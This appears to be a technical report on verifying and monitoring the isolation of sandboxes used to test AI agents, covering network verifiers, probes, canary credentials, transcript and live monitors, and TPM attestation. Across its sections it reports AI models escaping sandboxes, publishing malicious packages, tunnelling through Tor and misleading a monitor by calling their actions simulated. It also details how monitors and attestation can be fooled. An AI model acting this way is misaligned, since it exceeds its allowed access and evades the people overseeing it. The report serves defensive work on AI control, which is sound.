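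Kazemian and colleagues tested the method on Stanford University's backbone network, which had about 1,500 filter rules in addition to its forwarding tables. They confirmed that the intended restrictions between the student dormitories and the computer science department were in force. They also found 12 paths on which packets could circulate endlessly. Each virtual network had its own protection against such loops, but packets could pass from one virtual network to another and back.

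### Checking each change as it happens

A reachability test on the Stanford network took 13 seconds, which is fast enough for a periodic check but too slow to approve each change in a network that changes many times a second. *VeriFlow* (Khurshid, Zou and colleagues, 2013) is fast enough to do this in software-defined networks, where a central controller sends forwarding rules to all the devices. It sits between the controller and the devices and intercepts each rule before it is installed. If a rule would violate a requirement, VeriFlow can discard it, or let it through and raise an alarm.

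VeriFlow is fast because it sorts packets into classes that every device treats alike, and examines only the classes that a new rule affects. In a simulation with 90,000 routing updates, 94.5 percent of the changes affected a single class. A failed link affects many more classes, so checking a link failure took 1.15 seconds on average. The prototype couldn't handle rules that rewrite headers. This would be a problem for many sandboxes, because a gateway that shares one public address among them has to rewrite the source address of each outgoing packet.

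*Real Time Network Policy Checking using Header Space Analysis* (Kazemian, Chang and colleagues, 2013) presents NetPlumber, which supports rules that rewrite packet headers. NetPlumber keeps a graph of which rules can pass packets to which others and updates only the part that a change affects.

Both tools need to detect every change, which is easiest when a single controller makes them all. In a conventional network, engineers and routing protocols can each alter the forwarding tables, so NetPlumber has to rely on notifications from the devices or query them frequently. A cloud sandbox falls between these two cases because its provider's audit log records only some changes.

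### Verifiers for clouds and datacentres

Batfish, an open-source verifier, reads configuration files and simulates how the routers would build their forwarding tables, so operators can check a change before deploying it. *A General Approach to Network Configuration Analysis*, which introduced the tool, describes tests on two large university networks. Batfish found many violations of the tested properties, and the operators confirmed that most were configuration errors and fixed several within a day.

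*Lessons from the evolution of the Batfish configuration analysis tool* (Brown, Fogel and colleagues, 2023) explains how Batfish's developers made it about a thousand times faster, partly by replacing a general logic language with binary decision diagrams, which represent large sets of packets compactly. Batfish can also analyse AWS networks, using descriptions that the operator downloads from Amazon's interfaces, as Batfish's *Analyzing public cloud and hybrid networks* shows. A testing organisation could therefore compare Batfish's answers with those of Amazon's own verifier. Agreement would be stronger evidence than either answer alone, although both tools would still depend on Amazon's description of the network.

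Tiros can use different solvers, and the choice matters for large networks. In tests on artificial networks with up to 100,000 machines, the SMT solver MonoSAT usually handled larger networks than Soufflé. But on one design with 10,000 machines, MonoSAT took almost an hour and Soufflé took 81 seconds. That design had a huge number of separate paths, and because the query was for all of them, MonoSAT had to run again for each one. A sandbox operator only needs to know whether any path exists.

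The closest published parallel to a sandbox check is a tool based on Tiros that the hedge fund Bridgewater Associates worked on with Amazon. It checks new network designs before deployment to prove that they contain no path through which an attacker could take data out. AWS customers can run similar checks with VPC Reachability Analyzer, which uses the same model, according to *Debugging network reachability with blocked paths*. If no path exists between two points, the service names a component that blocks traffic between them. After the first engineer's change in the example, it could show that the firewall now blocked the path, though it does not necessarily list every blocking component.

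Microsoft divides the problem into checks on individual routers. *Automated Analysis and Debugging of Network Connectivity Policies* (Jayaraman, Bjørner and colleagues, 2014) describes SecGuru, which checks the firewall policies of the company's Azure cloud. *Validating datacenters at scale* (Padhye, Agrawal and colleagues, 2019) adds RCDC, which checks forwarding tables. Azure's datacentres have a regular layout in which each router has a fixed role. The tools check each router against a local contract that describes its role, and if every router meets its contract, the whole network has the required properties. The checks can run in parallel and don't need a snapshot of the entire network.

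Microsoft reports that this catches drift from the intended state whatever its cause, including software bugs, faulty hardware and mistakes engineers make while troubleshooting. A testing platform that builds its sandboxes from a template has a similarly regular layout. Its contract could require each sandbox to have no default route and only one outbound destination. Such a contract is stricter than a reachability query, because it would reject either engineer's change even though the sandbox was still closed.

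### Proofs about access policies

An agent with the right cloud permissions can add a route or open a firewall itself, so a proof that a network is isolated also depends on who may change the network. *Semantic-based Automated Reasoning for AWS Access Policies using SMT* (Backes, Bolignano and colleagues) describes Zelkova, which translates an AWS access policy into a formula about who makes a request, the action and the resource. The policy grants a request if at least one "allow" statement matches it and no "deny" statement does.

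Zelkova's basic operation is to compare two policies. If P is the policy in force and B is an upper limit, a proof that

P ⇒ B

means that B allows every request that P allows. A testing organisation could write a B that excludes creating gateways, editing routes and changing firewall rules, and then check the permissions of every account the agent might obtain.

The translation can expose loopholes that are hard to see in the text. In one example, a message queue's policy checks that a message comes from the single allowed source only if the request names a source, so anybody can send a message by not naming one. A Rego policy that approves a container without labels has the same kind of gap.

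Until recently, Amazon's model covered only individual policies, although several often apply to one request. *Modeling the AWS Authorization Engine* (Barnett, D'Antoni and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which the owner of a storage bucket grants access to another account, which then grants access to one of its roles. The role can read the bucket, but someone who analyzed only the bucket's policy would conclude that it can't, because the policy names the account and not the role. A sandbox operator who checked policies separately could miss a permission in the same way. The paper's new tool, IAM-MultiPolicyAnalyzer, models how permissions pass from one party to another.

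*Stop Guessing and Start Proving*, whose speakers built their own simplified version of Zelkova, argues that formal guarantees are probably unnecessary for access policies. That may be true for many sandboxes, since a role with no permissions is easy to check by eye. A solver is more useful for the accounts of the surrounding test platform, which need some permissions and which an agent might take over.

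The following table gives the published scale and speed of the main verifiers.

| Verifier | What it checks | Scale of the test | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Header space analysis | Forwarding tables and filters | Stanford's backbone, over 757,000 forwarding entries | 13 seconds per reachability test, after 151 seconds to build the model |
| VeriFlow | Each new forwarding rule | 172 simulated routers | 0.38 milliseconds on average |
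| NetPlumber | Each new forwarding rule | Three networks, including Google's | 0.05 to 0.5 milliseconds per policy, on average |
| Batfish | Configuration files | Thousands of devices | Minutes |
| Tiros | AWS networks | 10,000 real snapshots | Median of 1.4 seconds with MonoSAT, 5.1 with Soufflé |
| SecGuru | Azure's routers | Hundreds of thousands of routers | Minutes |
| Zelkova | Single access policies | One million questions | 99 percent within 0.16 seconds |
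| IAM-MultiPolicyAnalyzer | Combined access policies | One million requests | 99 percent within 0.35 seconds |

These times come from different hardware, queries and years, so they can't be used to rank the tools. Most sandboxes are far smaller than these networks, so checking a sandbox should rarely be too slow to do after every change.

### When the model is wrong

A proof applies to a model of the network, and the real network may behave differently. If the model lets through packets that the real network blocks, the verifier raises a false alarm, but if it blocks packets that the real network lets through, the verifier can prove that an open sandbox is isolated. A cautious modeler therefore assumes that any component the model can't represent lets everything pass.

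AWS's *How Reachability Analyzer works* lists several gaps in Amazon's analyser. The service considers only IPv4 addresses, even if a machine also has an IPv6 address. A sandbox with a closed IPv4 path and an open IPv6 path could therefore pass the check. Czyz and colleagues found that forgotten IPv6 rules were common among the routers they tested. The service also doesn't support firewall rules based on lists of domain names or report traffic mirroring, which sends copies of packets to another destination.

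Devices can also fail to follow their configuration. Microsoft built an emulator called CrystalNet that runs the real software of network devices with production settings. The Register's *Microsoft reveals network simulator that keeps Azure alive* (2017) reports that router bugs outnumbered operator errors by six to one as a cause of outages. This ratio describes outages and may not hold for isolation failures. A proof based on configuration files assumes that such bugs are absent. Verifiers that read the forwarding tables from the devices, as header space analysis does, avoid part of this problem.

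Testing the model against the real system is a more direct remedy. Barnett and colleagues generated about 1,500 combinations of policies and requests and compared their model's decisions with those of Amazon's actual authorisation software. The two agreed every time. The tests also revealed two cases that the public documentation had not captured, so a model built from the documentation alone would have been wrong. The researchers tested how policies combine but assumed that the older model of individual policies was correct, so the results are strong evidence but don't prove that the model is correct. For a network, the equivalent is to send real packets and compare the outcome with the verifier's prediction.

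Other recent work tries to make models more accurate or easier to build. *Self-evolving network verifiers* (2026) cites a 2025 proposal for "model-free" verification and an upgrade intended to improve the accuracy and scale of Hoyan, the verifier for Alibaba's global network. *Proposal of an Automatic Verification Method for Network Configuration Model* (2025) describes a tool that identifies the settings responsible for a violation, which its developers tested by adding errors to the configuration of a working network. Somebody has to translate the settings of non-Cisco devices by hand, which can introduce more mistakes. *CB-VER* (2026) covers modular verification of the control plane, the part of a network that computes routes. This matters more for large networks with changing routes than for a sandbox with a short, fixed route table.

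Solvers can also fail to reach an answer. Zelkova returns "unknown" if it runs out of time or can't handle a feature of the policy. A sandbox operator should treat this result as an opening until someone resolves it.

### Incomplete snapshots and wrong queries

If the snapshot leaves out a gateway, the proof describes a network without that gateway and may not hold for the real one. The settings can also change while a program is collecting them. Suppose the program reads the route table just before one engineer adds the default route, and reads the firewall rules just after the other engineer widens them. The snapshot then contains a wide rule but no route, so the solver finds no opening, although the real sandbox is now open. The next snapshot would reveal the opening only if it was still there.

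The query can be wrong even if the model and snapshot are right. D'Antoni, Gacek and colleagues (2024) explain in *Projective model counting for IP addresses in access control policies* that one of Zelkova's criteria for calling a policy "public" is that it allows access from more than a certain number of addresses. This is sensible for finding exposed storage, but in a sandbox even one address outside the allowlist is too many, so an operator who reused this check would be proving the wrong property.

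The starting point of the query is just as important. Anthropic's internal research model reached the internet through the target machines of its exercise, which were online. A query that started only from the agent's own container might have found no path to the internet. Because the agent's task was to break into the targets, From(x) should have included their addresses as well. In general, it should include every machine that the agent might control during a run.

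A correct query, like a policy check, could have found the open access in these tests before the first run, but only if the person writing it knew the scenario was meant to be offline.

### Relays that pass traffic on

Network models represent the movement of packets, but a server can pass data on in new packets. When a sandbox requests a file from a package mirror, its packet ends at the mirror. The mirror may then open its own connection to the internet, fetch the file and send it back. No packet has travelled from the sandbox to the internet, so the formula is unsatisfiable and the proof is correct, but the agent may still be able to exchange data with the outside world. A name server that forwards lookups creates the same problem.

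A verifier can include such relays if somebody describes them. Tiros already does this for remote logins. Its rules state that one machine can tunnel to another if it can log in directly or through a chain of other machines. An operator could write similar rules for other relays:

canReach(a, b) ← canConnect(a, b)

canReach(a, c) ← canReach(a, b) ∧ relays(b) ∧ canReach(b, c)

The arrow means "if". The rules show that the sandbox can reach the internet if the sandbox can connect to the mirror and the mirror both relays traffic and can connect to the internet.

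These rules are crude because they assume that a relay forwards anything to anywhere. Under them, a sandbox whose proxy connects to the model provider counts as able to reach every system the proxy can contact. *Verifying Reachability in Networks with Mutable Datapaths* (2016) offers a more precise method, in which logical axioms describe how each intermediate device treats the packets it receives. For example, an axiom could state that a proxy forwards only well-formed requests to the model's interface. No solver can decide every formula of this kind, so the paper restricts the formulas to a simpler logic in which verification succeeds in practice.

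More detailed axioms also add assumptions. OpenAI's agents exploited a previously unknown flaw in a package mirror, so an axiom that the mirror only serves packages would have been false during that attack. The crude rule is safer for any component that an agent may attack. The operator can then limit the proxy to the model provider's servers and run the same query from the proxy's address. If that proof succeeds, even an agent that takes over the proxy can contact only those servers, unless it also breaks into something else. A mirror can hold copies of the necessary packages without any route to the internet.

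### Extending a proof to a whole run

A proof covers one snapshot of the network and no longer applies once the configuration changes. An operator can extend it to a whole run by mathematical induction, showing that the sandbox is isolated at launch and that every later change preserves isolation. Each change has to be checked before it takes effect, as in VeriFlow. If the check comes afterwards, a change that breaks isolation leaves the sandbox open for as long as it takes to detect the change, run the solver and repair the fault.

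Amazon offers part of this for access policies, since its AWS Config service can trigger a new Zelkova check whenever a policy changes. *AutoNet* (2024) goes further by starting with the desired reachability and calculating cloud settings that enforce it. The calculation took less than ten seconds for large networks and under a quarter of a second for more realistic requests.

The induction fails if a change bypasses the verifier. If an agent takes over its host and rewrites the host's firewall, later proofs can still succeed because they use the old rules. The proofs also can't detect that a domain on the allowlist has changed owners, because the formula contains addresses and ports but not the server operator's identity.

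## Probes, canaries and monitoring during a run

A verifier that works from outdated rules can prove that a sandbox is isolated when the real one is open. An operator can test the real sandbox directly with a probe, a harmless connection attempt that should fail. If the probe succeeds, the sandbox is open, whatever the configuration files and the provider's records suggest. A probe covers far less than a proof, because it tests only one kind of packet at one moment.

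Canaries and monitoring depend on what the agent does. A canary is a planted address, credential or listener that raises an alarm when somebody uses it. Monitoring means searching the network traffic or transcript for signs that the agent has left the sandbox.

### Sending a probe

To probe a sandbox, an operator needs a listener, which is a server on the public internet that records every packet it receives, and a prober, which is a small program that runs where the agent runs. One round of probing could have four steps:

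1. The prober creates a random label for the round.
2. It tries to open a connection to the listener's numerical address, then sends the listener a single packet that needs no reply. It does both over IPv4 and again over IPv6.
3. It asks the sandbox's name server to look up a name that contains the label and belongs to a domain the operator owns.
4. A control program outside the sandbox compares the prober's results with the listener's record.

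The listener is necessary because the prober can observe only its own end of the exchange. If a firewall lets packets out but drops the replies, the prober reports a failure even though an agent could send data out by the same path. The prober can also report a success when nothing has left the sandbox, because some proxies accept every connection before checking whether to forward it. METR's strictest virtual machines answer every name lookup with a placeholder, so a successful lookup there does not indicate a leak either.

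Steps 2 and 3 have to be separate because a prober that always starts from a domain name stops when the lookup fails, without testing whether a direct connection to a numerical address would have worked. The random label prevents the name server from reusing an old answer, so any lookup that escapes has to reach the operator's own name server.

The listener's address must not be on the allowlist. If it were, every probe would succeed, and the agent could reach a server outside the sandbox.

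### Showing that the prober works

A probe can fail because the sandbox is isolated, but also because the prober has crashed, the listener is down or somebody mistyped an address. Each probe that should be blocked therefore needs a matching permitted probe that uses the same program, protocol and starting point, runs at about the same time, and differs only in its destination. In the sandbox from the earlier examples, the permitted probe would go to the model's proxy at 10.0.5.10 on port 443. That sandbox has no permitted destination for packets that need no reply, so its operator would need to add an internal test server to receive them.

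The permitted probe doesn't test the listener. For that, a machine outside the sandbox has to contact the listener in the same way.

| Permitted probe from the sandbox | Test of the listener from outside | Blocked probe reaches the listener | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Succeeds | Succeeds | No | The tested path is closed |
| Fails | Succeeds | No | None, because the prober may be broken |
| Succeeds | Fails | No | None, because the listener may be down |
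| Either | Either | Yes | The tested path is open |

Anthropic's bioweapon filters, another safeguard that lacked such a control, were off for eleven months, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. A setting that turned off blocking had also turned off the classifier's logs, so the lack of alarms looked the same as a lack of dangerous requests. One harmless test request a day, written to trigger the filter, would have exposed the fault on the first day.

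Operators can test the whole chain by running the prober in a sandbox they have deliberately left open, with no agent inside, and confirming that the alarm reaches a person.

### The chance of catching a brief opening

Suppose the prober completes a round every t minutes, and a path opens at a random moment and stays open for d minutes, where d is shorter than t. As with periodic scans of the settings, the chance that a round falls within the opening is d/t. The opened path must also be one that the prober tests. If s is the share of paths probed, and every path is equally likely to open, the chance of detection is

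P = s × d/t.

If the opening lasts for t minutes or more, at least one round falls within it, so P = s.

The longest of Anthropic's incident runs took about 34 hours. A prober that runs every five minutes would complete 408 rounds in that time. The table compares this prober with an hourly one.

| Length of the opening | Every 5 minutes, all paths | Every 5 minutes, half the paths | Every hour, all paths |
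|---|---|---|---|
| 30 seconds | 10% | 5% | 0.8% |
| 2 minutes | 40% | 20% | 3% |
| 5 minutes | 100% | 50% | 8% |
| 1 hour | 100% | 50% | 100% |

In the example of the port that an engineer opened at hour nine, a prober running every five minutes would test the port twice in the ten minutes it was open, while an hourly scan of the settings would have a one-in-six chance of catching it. If the port stayed open, the prober would find it after two and a half minutes on average.

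Anthropic says its incident runs lasted between 10 and 34 hours. If Mythos 5 worked at a steady pace for a run of that length, each of its 1,881 actions took about 20 to 65 seconds, so it could have completed between five and 16 of them between rounds of checks five minutes apart. It published its malicious package about 1,370 actions after it first reached the internet, which at the same pace is between seven and 25 hours, so an alarm within five minutes would have left plenty of time to stop the run.

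Probes on a fixed timetable can miss every occurrence of a regular event, which the formula doesn't account for. Suppose a scheduled job opens a port for one minute at two minutes past every hour, making 34 openings in a 34-hour run. With an independent 20 percent chance of catching each opening, a prober would almost certainly catch at least one. But a prober that runs exactly every five minutes, starting on the hour, will never catch any. Choosing a random moment within each five-minute period solves this, although two consecutive rounds can then be almost ten minutes apart.

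Random timing also helps an operator interpret a clean record. If 408 rounds at random moments all find a path closed, the operator can conclude with 95 percent confidence that the path was open for less than about 0.7 percent of the run, or 15 minutes in total. The path could still have opened once for a few minutes, which might be all an agent needs.

These are calculations. No testing organisation appears to have published measurements of how often or how quickly its probes find an opening. The study of forgotten IPv6 rules comes closest to continuous testing of network controls, but its connection requests came from outside the networks and only every two weeks.

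### Openings that probes miss

The hardest quantity to estimate is s, because an operator can count only the paths that somebody has thought of. In the Irregular environments, a prober in Opus 4.7's container would have found the opening before the model's first action. But a prober in the internal research model's container might have reported in every round that the sandbox was closed, because the way out led through the target machines. A simple prober would also have lacked the credentials that Mythos 5 used to get out. Probes therefore need to start from every machine that the agent might take over, as the query in a formal proof does.

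Probes can also miss narrow exceptions. If the engineer at hour nine had opened port 443 to a single package server rather than to all addresses, the agent could have reached that server, but every probe to the listener would still have failed. Checking the firewall rules easily finds such an exception, so it makes sense to use both methods.

The prober's traffic may also take a different route from the agent's. If the prober runs on the host, its packets may follow the host's rules instead of the sandbox's. A Kubernetes network policy applies to groups of containers that its author selects by label, so a prober with the wrong label may face different restrictions from the agent. A prober that obeys the sandbox's proxy settings tests only the proxy, but an agent can ignore those settings, as OpenClaw did in AISI's experiment. One solution is to run the prober in a second container that shares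 the sandbox's network interface but has its own files and processes. Its packets then leave by the same route as the agent's, and the agent can't easily stop the prober or falsify its results.

Relays such as package mirrors need their own probes. A prober can test whether a mirror forwards arbitrary requests by trying to fetch a page from the listener through it. This test couldn't have found the flaw that OpenAI's agents exploited in such a mirror, because nobody knew about the flaw in advance.

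A capable model can look for paths that nobody listed. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) recommends that outside testers let the model analyse the sandbox's configuration and then try to escape, with instructions to stop and report if it succeeds. People should supervise the trial closely and run it without internet access, ideally inside a second sandbox. This could raise s considerably, but it takes too long to repeat every few minutes, so it is better for designing the set of probes than for replacing them.

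### Canary addresses and credentials

A probe can find an open path even if the agent never notices it. A canary gives no information until someone uses it, but it can expose a path the operator never thought to test. For example, an operator could leave a cloud key in a file in the sandbox. The key is valid but has no permissions, and the cloud provider records every attempt to use it. No attempt can reach the provider from a sealed sandbox, so a recorded attempt shows that a path is open and that the agent has used it.

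Security researchers call such a planted piece of information a honeytoken. *CanaryTrap* (2020), which uses honeytokens to detect apps that misuse data from social networks, requires a channel that the defender can monitor reliably. For a sandbox, this means the key must exist only inside it, so that only the agent could have used it. If each run has a different key, evaluators can also tell which run the agent escaped from.

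The name of a fictional target can also serve as a canary. An operator can register the matching domain and point it to a listener, so an agent that looks for the company on the real internet reaches the operator instead of a stranger. In Irregular's scenario, the registration would have failed because the domain already had an owner, which would have exposed the conflict while engineers were still designing the test. Owning the domain also prevents anyone else from registering it later, but it doesn't cover similar names, such as the one that misled a model in Irregular's tests.

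How often a canary works depends partly on how many real credentials surround it. Suppose an agent finds m real credentials and k canaries, can't tell them apart and tries one at random. The chance that it picks a canary is

k / (m + k).

If an agent picks one credential at random from a set of four real ones and one canary, the chance of detecting it is 20 percent. If it tries three of the five, the chance is 60 percent, and if it tries them all, detection is certain. An agent that works for many hours will probably try most of the credentials it finds, so the number of canaries matters less than it would against an intruder who has time for only one attempt.

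It matters whether the canary is convincing. *Caught in the Act(ivation)* (2026), a paper on detecting AI agents that leak credentials, generates canaries from models of what real credentials in each format look like, then measures whether statistical tests can distinguish them from real ones. Passing these tests doesn't prove that a canary is undetectable. A language model might notice something that a test of characters would miss, such as a key that has no reason to be in a particular file.

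Studies of decoys in other settings give encouraging but limited results. *WiP* (2024), a review of several layers of deception, describes an experiment in which students played bankers who could earn a larger commission by misusing the bank's data to refer customers to a private lender. When fake loan requests made up 20 percent of the list, the researchers detected all the loans the students had referred. But the fakes offered unusually large commissions, so the result may not hold for less attractive bait. In a sandbox, equally attractive bait would look like a way to the flag, and an agent might spend hours pursuing it and score below its actual ability.

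The same review points out that a beacon, a hidden element in a file that contacts the defender when somebody opens it, may send no signal if the intruder reads the file offline. This is a weakness for a company trying to catch thieves, but it makes beacons useful to a sandbox operator, because a signal can arrive only if the sandbox has a way out.

Decoys can also shorten the delay before an alarm. Websites can store false passwords, called honeywords, alongside the real ones, so that a thief who steals the list and tries a false one sets off an alarm at the moment of login. *Advancing Honeywords for Real-World Authentication Security* (2025) cites industry data in which 46 percent of organisations detected attacks only after the targeted accounts had been compromised, and another 27 percent detected them even later. These figures describe organisations' ordinary defences and do not test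 honeywords.

False alarms are the main difficulty with honeywords. According to *The Impact of Exposed Passwords on Honeyword Efficacy* (2023), it is far from clear that any method of generating them can achieve both few misses and almost no false alarms. Sandbox operators have an easier task. Nobody has to choose or remember a canary key, so it can be a long random string that nobody will enter by accident.

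Canaries inside the exercise are less reliable. An agent in a cyber test often scans the whole network to find its target, so contact with an unused internal address doesn't necessarily mean that it is straying. The most informative canaries are those that an agent can trigger only from outside the sandbox. However, they raise the alarm only after the agent has reached outside, and it may have contacted a real company before it reached the canary.

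### Watching network traffic

Traffic monitoring records the connections that leave a sandbox, usually at the gateway. For a sealed sandbox, the software can simply raise an alarm on any packet to a destination off the allowlist. It doesn't have to judge what the agent intended, and even traffic from an ordinary software update is evidence that the sandbox has an opening.

The log has to include the traffic that the firewall permits. Many operators look mainly at blocked connections, which show what the agent has tried. But if somebody opens the firewall, the agent's connections succeed, so the list of blocked ones gets shorter even though the sandbox is now unsafe. A gateway also can't record packets that leave by another route, and its log shows nothing unusual when an agent misuses a permitted component, as OpenAI's agents did with their package mirror. To notice that the mirror had begun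 to reach the internet, an operator would also have to monitor the mirror's outbound traffic.

Monitoring is much harder when a test is deliberately given internet access, because a connection to an outside server is no longer suspicious in itself. On the morning of July 28, AISI's security team received an alert that data was leaving a test system through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. The evaluation team began reviewing the agent's activity within minutes, and within an hour of the alert AISI had stopped all the runs and isolated the relevant machines. But the agents' unsanctioned actions had begun on July 25, so AISI took up to three days to notice the problem.

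The alert depended partly on luck. The agent had used Tor to get around some of GitHub's restrictions, and a connection to GitHub without Tor would have been much harder to distinguish from the downloads for which AISI had allowed internet access. AISI's general security monitoring detected the traffic, and AISI had no system designed to monitor the evaluation in real time. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that such monitoring was in place by October 1, along with tighter controls on internet access.

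### Searching transcripts afterwards

Anthropic's searches for past incidents are the largest published example of transcript monitoring. The first search used an AI agent to save time and found six bad runs among 141,006. Anthropic later explained that it had searched only runs in which it believed a model could have obtained internet access, and that it had missed a set of transcripts from runs that also turned out to have had access. Any operator that relies on its records of which sandboxes were online to choose which runs to search may leave out those that were online by mistake.

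The second search avoided most of this risk by covering about 481 million transcripts, including many from training and from evaluations unrelated to cybersecurity. The first stage looked for signs of internet access, such as public network addresses and web addresses, and flagged 9.2 million transcripts, or about 1.9 percent. Claude reviewed these in the second stage. The search found the four known incidents again and nothing else as severe.

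Anthropic's search found the known incidents again, which shows, somewhat as a permitted probe would, that it could recognise what it was looking for. This is weaker evidence than a blind test would give, because Anthropic already knew what these incidents looked like when it ran the search. A search at this scale also has to be very precise. The four incidents comprised seven runs, about one in every 1.3 million transcripts in the second stage. A reviewer that wrongly flagged only one transcript in 10,000 would have produced 920 false alarms.

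Most organisations can't search on this scale after every test. Before the incidents, Anthropic monitored some high-risk evaluations in real time but generally ran automated reviews on only a sample of transcripts afterwards. The company hasn't said how large the sample was, but a simple calculation shows how little a small one achieves. If reviewers choose 1 percent of the 141,006 runs at random, each of the six bad runs has a 99 percent chance of being left out. The chance of including at least one is therefore

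1 − 0.99⁶ ≈ 0.06,

or about 6 percent. For an even chance, the reviewers would need to check about 11 percent of the runs, and for a 95 percent chance about 39 percent, or some 55,000 runs. All of this assumes that they recognise a bad run when they see one.

Human reviewers couldn't keep up with even the 1 percent sample. The ai.rud.is (2026) summary of Anthropic's August risk report describes a separate system that monitors the company's internal use of AI agents and sends researchers about 50 runs a week to review manually. At that rate, reviewing the sample's 1,410 transcripts would take about 28 weeks.

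Probing would have been a much easier way to find the problem than reviewing transcripts. Reviewers look for the rare runs in which a model found an opening and misused it, while a probe only has to detect the opening. If a standing fault affected every run of a scenario, a probe from the right machine would have found it in the first run, before the model had done anything. Reviewers might have to read thousands of harmless transcripts from the same open sandbox before finding one that revealed the problem.

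Transcript searches can still reveal things that probes can't. When Anthropic ran automated monitors over its recent internal evaluations, it found various sandbox misconfigurations that models had used, although none had led to a break-in outside the sandbox. An operator who finds such a misconfiguration in a transcript can add a probe for it.

### Monitors that read along

A live monitor examines the agent's reasoning and actions during the run. After the July incidents, Anthropic built a classifier that looks for attempts to probe or escape a sandbox and for unexpected internet access. The classifier can block a command before it runs, end the task and alert a person.

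Such monitors are hard to use in cyber tests because attacks are normal there. Irregular explains that existing security tools and most classifiers flag the legitimate parts of an exercise, so a monitor has to know which targets belong to the scenario. Models also try many unexpected things, and incidents are hard to find among them because fewer than one in 10,000 of the firm's advanced simulations led to one.

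When bad runs are rare, even a good monitor produces mostly false alarms. Suppose one run in 10,000 is bad, and a monitor catches 99 percent of bad runs but flags 1 percent of good ones. In 10,000 runs, it will raise about 100 false alarms and one correct one. The problem is worse if the monitor judges each action separately. If it raised one false alarm per 10,000 actions, a run as long as Mythos 5's would have a 17 percent chance of at least one false alarm.

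Monitoring a run in several stages can reduce false alarms. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes a system that begins with activation probes, which read a model's internal activity and are unrelated to network probes. These are followed by a reviewing model, an investigating agent, a further automated investigation and finally a human response. If two stages each flagged 1 percent of good runs independently, only one good run in 10,000 would be flagged by both. In practice the stages are unlikely to be independent, because the same misleading text can cause errors in more than one of them.

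In Anthropic's tests on its own incidents, its new live monitors reliably caught the behaviour. An offline monitor, which reads transcripts afterwards, would have caught two of the three incidents tested but would probably have missed the one involving Mythos 5. The model had repeatedly stated in its reasoning that everything was simulated, which led the monitor to classify the attack as permitted. The monitor did much better when researchers removed the reasoning and left only the instructions, the actions and their results.

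Hiding the reasoning from the monitor does not work in every case. With the internal research model, the monitor would probably have found nothing if the model had not noticed the harm and described it in its reasoning, because the commands and results alone looked too much like an ordinary exercise. An operator could run the monitor both with and without the reasoning and accept an alarm from either run, but this would also add false alarms.

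These tests are a weak guide to future performance. Anthropic built the live monitors after the incidents to catch this kind of behaviour, and only a few transcripts were available to test them on. A monitor can do well on known cases and still miss a new escape route. AISI's *Technical primer* of December 2026 cautions that the effectiveness and limits of many monitoring techniques are poorly understood.

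Monitoring may also become harder. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) used AISI's pre-release tests of models to track the properties that make it possible to catch an agent doing something undesirable. They found that many of these properties are weakening, some faster than they had expected. This trend affects network probes less because they don't require anyone to interpret a model's reasoning, but a more capable agent may be better at finding the prober and interfering with it.

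## Attestation of the machines and their settings

An agent that takes over the machine hosting its sandbox can falsify what the machine reports, including its firewall rules and the results of any prober running on it. Remote attestation gives the operator a report that is much harder to forge. A chip in the machine signs a record of the software and settings the machine has loaded, and another machine compares the record with approved values. But the record covers only what the machine can measure about itself, so it leaves out the routes and firewalls elsewhere in the cloud provider's network that a sandbox's isolation often depends on.

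### From a hardware key to a signed report

Many servers contain a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a chip with signing keys that never leave it. In *PRA-TLS*, Sasaki, Ishikawa and colleagues (2026) explain that each TPM has a permanent endorsement key, which its manufacturer can certify. A second key, the attestation key, signs the reports. The endorsement key lets an outsider confirm that the attestation key belongs to a genuine TPM.

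When the machine starts, each piece of software measures the next one before handing over control. It computes a hash, a short fingerprint that changes if the data change. The firmware measures the bootloader, and the bootloader measures the kernel. The TPM stores the results in registers, which it updates by the rule

new value = H(old value ‖ m),

where H is the hash function, m is the new measurement and ‖ means that the two are joined end to end. Each value depends on all earlier ones, so if somebody alters, omits or reorders a measurement, the final value will be different. Only a restart clears the registers that record the boot.

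*RFC 9334*, an architecture by Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues published by the Internet Engineering Task Force, defines the roles in attestation. The attester is the machine that produces evidence about itself, the verifier appraises this evidence, and the relying party acts on the result. An endorser, usually the hardware manufacturer, vouches for the signing hardware. A reference value provider supplies the values that the evidence should match.

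For a sandbox, the attester could be the host, and the relying party could be the program that decides whether a run may start. One exchange then has five steps:

1. The verifier sends the host a nonce, a random number it has never used before, and names the registers it wants to see.
2. The TPM signs the nonce together with the values of those registers. This signed reply is called a quote.
3. The host returns the quote and its log of individual measurements.
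4. The verifier checks the signature and the nonce, then recalculates the register values from the log to see whether they match the signed ones.
5. The verifier compares the log entries with the reference values and sends the result to the relying party.

The nonce shows that the signature is new. The verifier in Keylime, an open-source attestation system, once sent the same nonce every time in one mode of operation, according to an advisory reproduced in Corgea's *Keylime has a hardcoded attestation challenge nonce that allows replay attacks*. An attacker with full control of a machine could therefore collect valid quotes in advance and send them after changing the software. One of OpenAI's agents gained full control of the virtual machine around its sandbox, so operators of cyber tests have to consider an attacker with this much access.

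A recent signature can cover old measurements. Birkholz and colleagues point out that a machine may collect measurements long before it signs them, and that its state can change immediately afterwards.

The TPM also cannot check whether a measurement is accurate. Keylime's *Attestation Security* explains that the TPM accepts measurements from any program, so the verifier has to trust the firmware, bootloader and kernel that supply them. Secure Boot checks their signatures, but an attacker can still install an old bootloader that has a known flaw and a valid signature. The verifier should therefore compare the bootloader's hash with a current list.

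### At boot, during a run and in enclaves

Attestation at boot shows what software a machine started with, so, like any other launch check, it doesn't detect changes made later in a 34-hour run. Repeated attestation also covers what the machine loads later. The Linux kernel's Integrity Measurement Architecture (IMA) can hash files as programs run or open them, and add each hash to a TPM register. Keylime collects the IMA log and a new TPM quote at regular intervals. *Bootstrapping and Maintaining Trust in the Cloud* (Schear, Cable and colleagues, 2016), which introduced Keylime, notes that the interval determines how long a violation can go undetected.

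Repeated attestation can detect events that begin and end between two checks, which periodic scans and probes can miss. If an agent runs an unapproved program for ten seconds and then deletes it, the log entry remains, and the agent can't remove the entry without causing a mismatch with the register. The next quote will reveal the program. A quote at the end of a run can therefore cover the whole run, as long as the machine has not restarted.

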